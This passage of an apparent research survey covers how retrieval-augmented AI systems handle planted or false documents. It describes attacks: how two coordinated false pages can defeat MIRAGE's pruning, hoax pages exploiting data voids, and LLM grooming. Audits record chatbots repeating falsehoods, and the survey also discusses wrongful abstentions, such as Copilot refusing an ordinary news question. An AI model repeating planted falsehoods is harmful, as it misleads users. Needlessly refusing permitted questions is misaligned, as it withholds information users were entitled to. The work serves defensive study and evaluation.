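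1. **Extract claims.** The system retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. **Build a graph.** It pairs similar sentences from different passages. A small model trained to compare texts then judges whether one sentence supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each support or contradiction becomes a weighted link between two claims.
3. **Look for counter-evidence.** For up to eight claims, the system searches again with words such as "myth", "dispute" and "correction" added, and penalises a claim if the results contradict it.
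4. **Prune.** It removes claims one at a time for as long as doing so improves the total score of the remaining set.
5. **Apply a gate.** It checks whether the remaining claims are consistent enough and come from at least two web domains.
6. **Answer.** If the set passes, the model must answer from the listed claims and add no unverified facts. If it fails, the model sees no documents and answers from its own knowledge.

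The pruning step starts by giving each claim a score:

s = ln(1 + n) + 0.5t + 0.3r.

Here n is the number of claims that support it, t is a trust rating for its domain, and r is how highly the search ranked its passage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trust rating is 0.80 for government sites, 0.50 for ordinary commercial sites and 0.20 for forums. The total for a set is the sum of these scores, plus the strength of each supporting link, minus the strength of each contradiction.

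In the wage example, suppose the official record ranks first (r = 1) and the altered page, on a commercial site, has r = 0.9. Neither has any support, so the record scores 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 and the altered page scores 0.25 + 0.27 = 0.52. If the contradiction between them has a strength of 0.95, keeping both gives a total of 0.27. Keeping only the altered page gives 0.52 and keeping only the record gives 0.70, so the system removes the altered page.

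Suppose a second commercial site repeats $11.75. Each false claim now supports the other, which adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to its score and raises it to 1.21. If the link between them has a strength of 0.9, keeping all three claims gives a total of 2.12, while removing the official record gives 3.32, so the system deletes the true figure. The two false claims agree and come from different domains, so they pass the gate, and the model receives $11.75 as a verified claim. This calculation ignores the search for counter-evidence, but an equal penalty of 0.95 on each claim would not change the result. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation may appear trustworthy.

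The gate closes only if contradictions make up more than 98% of the links in the pruned set. A set with 40 contradictions and one supporting link would pass, since 40/41 is 97.6%, but a set with one contradiction and no supporting links would not.

### MIRAGE under mixed and full pollution

To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite passages so that each contained at least one checkable error. Half of the 20 passages were altered in the mixed condition, and all 20 in the full condition. The questions came from four collections of prompts for long answers, including requests for biographies.

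VeriScore measured factuality by splitting each answer into claims and checking them against web search results. The score, out of 100, combines the share of claims that the results support with the number of supported claims relative to a typical answer. The table gives averages over the four collections. "Plain" means the model answered from the passages without a defence.

| Model | No documents | Clean: plain | Clean: MIRAGE | Mixed: plain | Mixed: MIRAGE | Full: plain | Full: MIRAGE |
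|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 87.6 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 39.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 54.4 | 80.5 | 37.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 41.7 | 71.9 | 25.1 | 70.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 45.1 | 74.9 | 32.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.8 | 72.1 | 78.5 | 46.6 | 75.0 | 30.9 | 71.4 |

With mixed passages, MIRAGE raised every model's score by 26 to 30 points, putting each above its score with no documents. The gate rejected the evidence for 51% of these questions, so about half of the answers came from the models' own knowledge. The improvement over answering without documents suggests that true claims that passed the filter helped with the other half.

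With full pollution, the gate rejected the evidence every time. MIRAGE then has the model answer without documents, so it should do about as well as the no-documents condition. It scored 2 to 3 points higher, but Eletter and colleagues note that MIRAGE's fallback prompt also tells the model to be open about uncertainty and avoid speculation, and they say the higher score should not count as a gain from using evidence.

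A defence that falls back on the model's own knowledge is limited by what the model knows. On biographies, GPT-4o mini scored 84.5 with clean documents and 59.0 with none. Under full pollution, it scored 22.7 without MIRAGE and 61.9 with it. MIRAGE avoided most of the damage from the false documents but could not supply the missing facts. The gate also rejected 13% of the clean document sets.

Eletter and colleagues compared MIRAGE with ten other defences, including TrustRAG and RobustRAG. With GPT-4o mini, all ten scored lower than the model did without documents, on all four collections and under both kinds of pollution. The models' training data already covered these subjects well, so the comparison may not hold for private records or recent events.

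The test may make the gate look better than it is. The system takes a passage's domain from its web address and treats all passages without an address as coming from a single "unknown" domain. The prompt for writing the false passages forbade web addresses, so unless the researchers carried over the original addresses, every fully polluted set would fail the two-domain requirement regardless of its content. Removing that requirement lowered GPT-4o mini's score under full pollution from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the limit on contradictions lowered it only to 74.2. A fairer test would give the false passages realistic addresses.

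### Whether pruning removes true facts

Eletter and colleagues report how many claims MIRAGE kept in a sample of 30 questions, but not how many of the removed claims were true.

| Passages | Claims before pruning | Claims kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.0 | 41.7 | 9% |
| Mixed | 50.0 | 40.6 | 19% |
| Fully polluted | 51.2 | 40.9 | 20% |

The clean passages contained no planted errors, so most of the 9% of claims removed from them were probably true. Removing them did not lower the factuality scores, perhaps because they were repetitive or irrelevant. Pruning also left many false claims in place. The 20 altered passages each contained at least one error, so there should have been about 20 or more false sentences, but pruning removed only about 10 claims in total. The gate must therefore have accounted for most of the effect in that condition.

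When pruning does remove a true fact, the model is likely to omit it from the answer, because the prompt forbids adding facts that are not on the list and the model isn't given a record of what the system deleted. The prompt also instructs the model to say if the claims are insufficient, but a model writing about a shop's obligations might not detect that the minimum wage is missing. VeriScore might not detect the loss either, because it counts the true claims in an answer, so a true sentence about holiday pay can make up for the missing minimum wage.

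### Other methods from 2026

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses disagreement between documents to choose between three kinds of reply. A small model reads each of five passages, identifies the answer the passage supports and scores the strength of the evidence. The system then combines the scores into an uncertainty value between 0 and 1. The main model answers directly below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree from 0.35 up to 0.65, and abstains at 0.65 or above.

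Suppose the official record and the altered page each support their figure with a strength of 0.8, leaving 0.2 undecided. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their shared uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. By default, the system converts 60% of the conflict into uncertainty, so the total uncertainty is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 ≈ 0.42, and the model should report both figures. With only an irrelevant page, the uncertainty would be close to 1 and the model would abstain. With only the altered page, it would be about 0.2 or less and the model would answer $11.75. The method detects missing and conflicting evidence, but not a false document that no other source contradicts.

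On a set of questions with unreliable or contradictory documents, the method produced unsupported claims in 34.8% of replies, compared with 45.3% for an earlier method called Corrective RAG. It abstained more often than Corrective RAG (39.2% compared with 25.1%), but it also properly explained a larger share of the real conflicts (51.2% compared with 35.2%), so it did not only replace false answers with refusals. More than a quarter of its refusals and non-committal answers were still unwarranted. On multi-step questions without conflicts, it abstained 5.2% of the time, less than half as often as Corrective RAG.

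Raising the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80, which should make the system answer more readily, lowered abstention to 28.4% and also lowered unsupported claims, to 32.1%. Stricter thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50 increased both. This is surprising because, if the uncertainty value tracked the risk of error well, fewer abstentions should have meant more errors. Hossain and colleagues describe the results as the expected trade-off, but abstention and unsupported claims moved in the same direction.

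In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge individual facts instead of whole documents. A language model breaks each document into short statements and rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10. The system combines this rating with the statement's relevance to the question, links the best statements into chains of reasoning, and gives the chains to the model that answers. In principle, the system can use a true fact from a document that also contains a false one.

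Jiang and colleagues planted one false document for each HotpotQA question, which reduced Llama 3 8B's exactly correct answers from 49.9% to 19.3%. The ReliableRAG method raised them to 53.4% with ideal credibility ratings, which the researchers set according to whether they had planted the document. With ratings from a language model, the figure was only 40.3%, so the method still recovered much of the loss. The researchers also found that giving too much weight to credibility could lower accuracy, which they attribute to excluding too much information. This fits the concern that filters remove true facts, but the study did not count missing facts or separate adoption of false information from abstention.

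*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Transparent Conflict Resolution, a method that gives the model three scores along with the question. These are estimates of whether the document is on topic, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. The model replaced its own answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the third score was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. This would protect well-known facts from false documents, but it would also stop accurate documents from correcting outdated beliefs that the model holds confidently.

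Ye and colleagues say that their method reduced the rate at which misleading documents overrode correct knowledge by 29.3 points. Their results table marks lower rates as better, but the rate for Llama 3 8B rises from 19.5 with a plain prompt to 61.9 with the method. Either the label or the claim must be wrong, so the published figures don't establish whether the method reduces adoption of false information.

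### Effects of each defence on the three failures

The table below also includes four defences from earlier sections: GRAB-RAG's comparison with memory, *MisleadQA*'s instruction to abstain on unresolved conflicts, CPB's gate on source type, and the deep-research prompt that lets an agent leave out doubtful claims. Where a study did not measure adoption or abstention separately, the table gives the nearest result. The last column has no results because none of these trials counted facts that an answer silently left out.

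| Defence | Adoption | Abstention | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify, older events | Rose by 6 to 53 points | Rose with true passages | Not measured |
| Verify, recent events | Fell in three models, rose in one, little change in two | Rose with true passages | Not measured |
| Adversarial-Aware, older events | Fell in all five models | Not reported; accuracy with true passages changed by less than 1 point | Not measured |
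| MIRAGE | Not measured; factuality rose | Not measured | Not measured |
| EvidentialRAG | Not measured; replies with unsupported claims fell from 45% to 35% | Rose from 25% to 39% | Not measured |
| ReliableRAG | Not measured; accuracy rose | Not measured | Not measured |
| Transparent Conflict Resolution | Unclear, because the published figures conflict | Not measured | Not measured |
| GRAB-RAG's memory comparison | Not reported; answers to misleading questions fell from 42% to 13% | Replaced half of the good answers | Not measured |
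| *MisleadQA*'s instruction, true and false passages together | Fell from 21% to 13% | Rose from 2% to 45% | Not measured |
| CPB's source-type gate | False answers fell from 32–47% to 6–9% | Not reported; correct answers fell from 65–77% to 58–65% | Not measured |
| Deep-research prompt (DeerFlow) | Fell from 60–76% to 37–57% | Not measured | Not measured |

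## Audits of chatbots and search assistants in use

In the trials above, researchers controlled both the documents and the prompt. An outside auditor of a commercial chatbot can only ask questions and read the replies, without seeing which pages the search step returned. Audits can show how often a product fails on a given set of questions, but they provide much weaker evidence of why it fails.

### NewsGuard's audits of false news claims

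NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. It uses neutral questions, leading questions that assume a claim is true, and malicious requests for help spreading it, according to Euronews (2025). Analysts record whether the chatbot debunks the claim, repeats it or fails to respond to it.

Repetition roughly corresponds to adoption, and non-response to abstention. However, a chatbot that writes a false story because a malicious prompt asked for one may be following the instruction rather than adopting a false claim from a page.

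NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table adds the June 2025 round from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and the July round from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Round | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
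| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The repetition rate was just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The newest round, in May 2026, covered 11 chatbots, but NewsGuard gives the rates from that round only to readers who fill in a form.

Between the two August rounds, non-response fell by 31 percentage points, while repetition of false claims rose by 17 and debunking by 14. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots that had declined to answer now searched the web and treated unreliable pages as credible. NewsGuard reported in its press release that the average fail rate doubled, but that a broader fail rate, which includes non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%.

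Whether the chatbots improved from 2024 to 2025 depends on how much harm a repeated falsehood does. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a debunk earns 1 point and a repeated falsehood loses L points. The average score was 0.51 − 0.18L in 2024 and 0.65 − 0.35L in 2025, so the chatbots improved only if L is below about 0.82. They got worse if repeating a falsehood does at least as much harm as debunking one does good.

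### Did web search replace abstention with repetition?

Between the August rounds, developers updated chatbots to answer more prompts and gave them access to the web, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The audits can't separate the effects of these two changes, and each round used different false claims.

The monthly figures don't show repetition simply replacing non-response either. From June to July 2025, both fell. From July to August, repetition rose by 15 points, but non-response could fall by at most 5, so most of the rise came from a drop in debunking. Each round tests ten claims, so one or two unusually convincing ones could produce much of a swing like this.

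Results for individual chatbots also count against a fixed trade-off between declining to answer and repeating false claims. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, according to The Decoder, but repeated almost half of them a year later. It was already a search product in 2024 and already answered every prompt, so neither adding search nor answering more prompts explains the increase. Claude and Gemini also answered every prompt in August 2025, but repeated false claims only 10% and 17% of the time, respectively. These rates are based on about 30 replies per chatbot, so small differences between products mean little.

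Some of the earlier non-responses probably had nothing to do with evidence. *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks* (Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024) tested three chatbots on 100 election questions in the two weeks before the UK election of July 2024. Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT and Perplexity generally answered. If a company blocks a whole subject, its chatbot will avoid repeating falsehoods about that subject without being any better at recognising them.

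### A false claim in reputable newspapers

The claim that chatbots repeated most often in June 2025 was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during the Iran-Israel war. Six of the 11 chatbots repeated it when asked what the flight data showed. Cargolux, the airline whose flights people had cited, had published a notice denying that any of its planes had entered Iranian airspace.

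An authoritative page therefore contradicted the claim, but *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had both published the claim, and NewsGuard itself rates them 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability. A chatbot that simply trusted established outlets would have accepted it. Talbot and Olson argue that chatbots repeat whatever is most widespread online, but they could not see whether the six chatbots had read Cargolux's notice and relied on the newspapers instead, or had never found it.

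### The 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard

A more recent audit, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), covered 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access a neutral and a leading question about each narrative. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, compared with 65% in August 2025. However, NPR's test had no malicious prompts, so the difference doesn't establish that chatbots improved.

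NPR checked whether each reply opened by giving the correct answer or challenging the premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A reply that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none counted as a complete failure, and any other counted as "muddled". A plain refusal would meet none of the criteria, so this scheme does not distinguish abstention from adoption of a false claim.

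The audit does pick up replies that state a falsehood and then qualify it. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI did not add until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A checker looking only for a caveat would count this reply as cautious, but many readers would have stopped before reaching the caveat.

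The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked the false narratives most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Google objected that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said its answers are based on search results and it encourages users to check the sources.

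Bing no longer shows a summary for the queries with false or muddled answers that NPR sent to Microsoft. This protects users but doesn't show that the system can now detect the falsehoods. Google also said that it had updated some replies. An auditor who repeated the same questions would therefore partly be measuring these repairs.

Anthropic and Meta replied in general terms. Anthropic said that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict, and Meta said that it builds in protections at every stage. OpenAI pointed to its published rules for model behaviour, which call for evidence from reliable sources.

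### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested assistants with ordinary news questions instead of false claims. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists then reviewed 2,709 replies from May and June 2025. The table shows how many had significant problems.

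| Type of problem | All assistants | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 15% (Copilot and Perplexity), 72% (Gemini) |
| Accuracy | 20% | 18% to 22% |
| Missing context | 14% | About 10% for three assistants, 23% for Copilot |
| Any of the study's criteria | 45% | 30% (Perplexity), 76% (Gemini) |

Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support and replies with no sources. An answer with these problems is hard to check but may still be true. The prompts also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged the assistants to attribute claims to the broadcaster that it had not made.

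Many of the factual errors came from outdated information, with no sign that anyone had planted it. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current Pope after he had died, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Outdated pages resemble the out-of-scope passages in *MisleadQA*, which were true but about a different date or place.

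The "missing context" category is the closest any large audit comes to measuring omission. When asked how the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian* was going, Copilot left out the death of a diver, which had delayed the work. In another answer, it cited an article about a debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one. ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, which implies a share of 11%. According to its source, researchers had studied only 29 of those events in detail, so the share among the events studied was 86%.

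In the last two cases, the assistant left out a fact that was on a page it cited. The journalists judged whether a non-expert could understand the answer, not whether it covered a fixed list of facts, so the 14% is not an omission rate. Copilot had the most problems of this kind, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested this was because it gave the shortest answers. That fits the idea that brevity causes omission. All three cases can be explained without a planted falsehood.

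The assistants declined to answer 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study that collected its replies in December 2024. One of the 17 was about a Norwegian doctor accused of abusing patients. Copilot called the question "off-limits", probably because of a safety rule rather than a lack of evidence, since the broadcaster NRK had covered the case extensively.

The EBU and BBC cite NewsGuard's figures and conclude that inaccuracy rises when assistants try to answer everything, but in the BBC's own data, refusals and errors both fell. Between its two rounds, refusals fell from 13 to 1, significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%, and problems with context from 22% to 13%. Gemini produced 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the second, yet its accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the rounds had only 362 and 237 replies,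 and some products had changed from paid to free versions. Still, it shows that assistants can refuse less often without making more errors, at least on ordinary questions.

The EBU and BBC do not appear to have published a later round. The closest newer work is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods associated with the more sensitive questions, but several left out necessary caveats, for example by presenting a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

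### A hoax about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing an invented championship in South Dakota. According to Futurism, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking within a day, but Claude did not adopt the false claim.

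At first, no authoritative page contradicted Germain's. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that search data for the subject was a flat line, so he had almost no competition. The hoax tested whether an assistant would accept a single unsupported page, not how it would choose between sources. It resembles the CPB tests in which models repeated an uncontested false claim at least 97% of the time, except that these products were not told the page was reliable.

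After news sites had published several articles exposing the hoax, The Donut (2026), a newsletter, found that Google's AI Overview was still repeating the ranking. Nobody outside Google could tell whether the system had retrieved these articles. It may have ignored the corrections or used an older copy of the web.

### Data voids

Germain's hoax exploited a data void, a subject on which searches return few results from legitimate sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes concerns that hostile states may target such gaps to influence chatbots, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

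How often chatbots repeat pro-Kremlin disinformation is disputed. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found little evidence of grooming, the deliberate spreading of false content online so that chatbots will repeat it. They attributed chatbots' references to such websites to gaps in the available information. Working from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots. In the replies, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

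The two studies used different prompts, which could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Timing may also matter, because a subject can stop being a data void once somebody publishes a correction. In a later test of two of NewsGuard's prompts, described in the UTS article, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots the same questions before and after it published its own fact checks. It lists more than 35 wrong answers from before publication, only six of which persisted afterwards. Two versions of Gemini, for example, still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real.

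This suggests that publishing a correction helps, but Full Fact didn't compare these claims with ones it left unchecked. Some answers might have improved anyway, since chatbots can give different replies to the same question on different days. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert quoted by NPR, says just telling a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. Many of the questions were about images and videos, where a chatbot can fail because it doesn't recognise the picture, whatever pages it finds.

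### How often sources really conflict

Comparing pages can help when sources conflict, but not in a data void where all the pages repeat the same falsehood. The product audits count repeating a falsehood as the same failure in both situations.

NPR's figures for ordinary search engines partly show the difference. NPR counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page uncritically repeated the false narrative. A user who read only that page would then have found no conflict. Search engines failed more often than chatbots failed to challenge the narrative. In some cases, the chatbots must therefore have drawn on something beyond the first page of an ordinary search, such as other searches or what they had learned in training.

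Liu and Roth cite the only general estimate of how often search results conflict, which is that Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. The estimate does not show how many of those conflicts included an authoritative page, and it is of little use for new political rumours, on which reliable reporting often arrives late. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

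The sources a product cites only roughly indicate what it retrieved. NPR found that state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed replies than in its successful ones, which is consistent with bad pages causing the failures. But harder questions may also return more of these sites, and a product can read a page without citing it. Citations can also be wrong. NPR describes a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. These auditors could not remove a suspect page and ask the question again, unlike the researchers who planted documents in deep-research systems.

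## How to measure the three failures

The product audits sorted replies into categories such as "debunked" and "muddled", which correspond only roughly to adoption, abstention and omission. In a controlled experiment, researchers know which documents the model received, which one it should follow and which false value to look for, so they can count each failure separately, although many studies still combine the results into a single score.

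### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions like the one about the minimum wage, and each prompt contains both the authoritative source and a planted false value. An omission here is an answer that lacks at least one required fact, with no notice that it is missing. The penalties are invented, and for simplicity neither system makes any other errors.

| Outcome | System A | System B | Cost of each |
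|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Adoption | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Abstention | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| Omission | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total cost** | **115** | **43** | |

Both systems are 70% accurate, but the total penalty for A's failures is more than two and a half times the total for B's. A has 18 more adoptions, B has 18 more abstentions, and their omissions are equal, so the totals differ by 18 times the difference between the penalties for an adoption and an abstention. Whatever the exact penalties, B is better as long as repeating a falsehood does more harm than declining to answer.

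Real models can differ in the same way. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, a 2026 paper on multiple-choice tests, removed two of the five answers from each group of reading questions, so some questions no longer had a right answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but by 42 points in how often they answered the unanswerable questions.

A groundedness score, which measures how much of an answer the retrieved documents support, is even less suitable. An answer of $11.75 is fully grounded because the altered page supports it. If the score excludes abstentions, both systems get 100%. If it counts them as ungrounded, A gets 95% and B gets 77%, so A looks better even though it repeats ten times as many falsehoods as B. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes such answers as "factually wrong and provenance-faithful", meaning they are false but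 come from the documents.

Some methods can raise groundedness and adoption together. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of context-aware decoding, which compares the model's word probabilities with and without a passage and favours the words that the passage makes more likely. If the passage contains a wrong date, the method may favour that date most.

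### Three rates and their denominators

The first rate to report is adoption:

adoption rate = replies that state the planted value as true ÷ all prompts that contain the planted value.

The adoption rate is 20% for A and 2% for B. The denominator includes abstentions because the rate should reflect how often a user would receive the false value. In GRAB-RAG, under the abstention rule, models adopted the planted value in 43.1% of misleading trials on Natural Questions and 10.5% on HotpotQA, a fourfold difference in risk. The difference looks much smaller when the figures are given as shares of the answers, at 69% and 52%.

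The second rate covers abstentions that were mistakes:

wrongful abstention rate = abstentions on questions that the authoritative source in the prompt answers ÷ all such questions.

This fraction is 5% for A and 23% for B. Its numerator and denominator both exclude questions whose prompts contain only irrelevant pages or only the altered page, since abstaining may be the right response to them.

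Setiawan's measure of lost answers uses a narrower denominator that excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so the model is not penalised for declining them. But this gives each model its own set of questions, so it is best to publish the rate with both denominators.

Adoption and wrongful abstention need to be reported together, because a model can reduce adoption just by answering less. Phi-4-mini gave the fewest answers to misleading questions in GRAB-RAG, but it answered only 61.6% of questions with supportive passages, compared with 69.3% for Qwen2.5 7B and 71.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Setiawan divided each model's answer rate on misleading questions by its rate on supportive ones and got 48.7% for Phi, 48.0% for Qwen and 51.1% for Llama, so most of Phi's apparent advantage came from answering less in general.

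The third rate counts facts rather than replies:

omission rate = required facts silently missing from the answers given ÷ all facts required in those answers.

Suppose each question requires four facts and each omission leaves out one. A then omits 5 of 380 facts (1.3%) and B omits 5 of 308 (1.6%). Including abstentions would add 92 missing facts to B's total and treat open refusals as undisclosed omissions. The numerator also excludes facts that the answer gets wrong, which count as adoptions or other errors, and missing facts that are acknowledged in the answer, which count as partial abstentions.

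This denominator can bias the comparison because it depends on which questions each system answers. If B abstains on the hardest questions, the rest are easier to answer completely. Comparing omissions only on questions that both systems answered removes much of this bias.

All three rates also require a record of what reached the prompt, because some errors begin before the model answers. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system resembling those used in industry and describe two such errors in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. In the first, the question was what prison terms two defendants had received, and the model gave only one because the retrieved passages did not include the other. In the second, the model answered that the context did not mention a defendant's prison term. The search step had found the term,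 but a later ranking step had not passed it on.

The first reply looks like an omission and the second like a wrongful abstention, but the model didn't have the missing fact in either case. The user lacks the fact either way, so developers should report rates for the whole system as well as for the model. Leung and colleagues list 16 types of error, including failures to abstain and incomplete answers. They exclude errors caused by adversarial inputs or faults in the documents, so their list has no type for adopting a planted falsehood.

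Totals also don't show which answers changed. Suppose System B is System A with a new defence. The defence may have turned 18 adoptions into abstentions and changed nothing else. Or it may have corrected 18 adoptions while turning 18 correct answers into abstentions. Both possibilities produce exactly the counts in the table, so researchers have to compare the systems question by question. Lai and Huang calculate the change in adoption, in percentage points, as

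100(b − c)/N,

where b is the number of questions with a new adoption, c is the number on which adoption stopped, and N is the number of questions. For o4-mini under the Verify prompt, this is 100(976 − 6)/1,825, or 53 points. Sorting the 976 by the earlier reply then shows how many of the new adoptions replaced correct answers.

### Replies that studies score differently

Two studies that use the same formulas can still report different rates because they classify the same reply differently. For example, *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a failure if the model corrects a false name in a text it was asked to summarise. The table shows how five sets of rules classify two kinds of reply.

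| Study | Reply gives only the true value | Reply gives both values |
|---|---|---|
| GRAB-RAG's misleading condition, by Setiawan | Failure | Failure |
| FutureBench, by Lai and Huang | Correct | No separate category |
| The SMeL Test's contradiction task, by Ahdritz and Kleiman | Correct | Wrong |
| CPB, by Li and colleagues | Correct | Counts as voicing the falsehood |
| *Harmful Factuality*, by Li and colleagues | Failure | Separate category |

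Counting correct answers as failures made little difference in GRAB-RAG because few answers were correct. It could make a large difference for models that answer more questions correctly. On FutureBench's older events, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers under the Baseline prompt and answered at least 52% of the questions correctly despite the false passage. Setiawan's rule would count both as failures, giving a failure rate of at least 95%.

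Each rule suits its own test, because GRAB-RAG's prompt tells models to use only the passages, whereas the Baseline prompt invites them to use their own knowledge. But a reader would learn almost nothing by comparing a failure rate from one benchmark with an adoption rate from the other.

The measured adoption rate also depends on how replies that give both values are counted. In CPB, when the store held one true claim and one false one, counting these replies as adoption raises the rate from 15% to 44%. In the SMeL Test, a reply that gives both *Britannica*'s figure and the fan fiction's gets the same score as one that gives only the fan fiction's. *Cited but Unused* counts an answer that asserts the false value as following the document, even if it also objects to that value.

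How a study counts replies that contain both values can also affect comparisons between models. Of the answers that *Cited but Unused* could not assign to memory or context, 58% contained both values for Qwen2.5 14B and 16% for Qwen2.5 7B. The best solution is to count these replies separately and record whether they state which value should prevail.

The reply format can also affect the results. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, adding a "none" option reduced false answers to unanswerable questions in every model, but made ten of the eleven models decline more answerable questions. When Madiraju told Gemma 4 E2B to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. Labels make abstentions easier to count, but they may also change how the model behaves, so an abstention rate means little without the prompt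 and reply format used.

### Truth or fidelity to the document

Some of these scoring rules differ because researchers disagree about what a correct answer is when the document is false. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If the question is who holds the office today, the old name is faithful to the passage but wrong, while a newer name may be right but isn't supported by the passage. If the question is who held the office according to the passage, the old name is correct.

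*Harmful Factuality* argues that a model should reproduce its source faithfully, even when the source is wrong. If a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, a teacher who asks for a summary needs to see that mistake, and a summary that silently corrects it misrepresents the essay. The researchers say exact reproduction also matters in law, medicine and research, where someone may need to analyse a document's errors. They found that larger models made such corrections more often and that a simple instruction roughly halved the rate.

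*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also scores models on fidelity, using passages that contradict what the models learned in training. It separates two errors, keeping the remembered answer and taking a wrong answer from the passage. The table shows how often each error occurred without a special method, with prompts that told models to follow the passage, and with changes to how models choose words.

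| Method | MuSiQue: kept own answer | MuSiQue: wrong answer from passage | SQuAD: kept own answer | SQuAD: wrong answer from passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompts | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Changes to word choice | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Pushing models to follow the passage by changing how they choose words increased the total number of errors on both datasets, even though an error here meant departing from the passage. If answers were scored on truth instead, many of the "kept own answer" errors would count as correct, because the model would have been right to reject the passage.

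Lai and Huang count the factual answer as correct under every prompt, including those that tell the model to rely on the passage. An adoption rate measures how often users would receive a false answer, whoever is to blame, and a developer who wrote such an instruction needs to know its effect. This scoring is therefore useful even though it arguably penalises a model for following its instructions.

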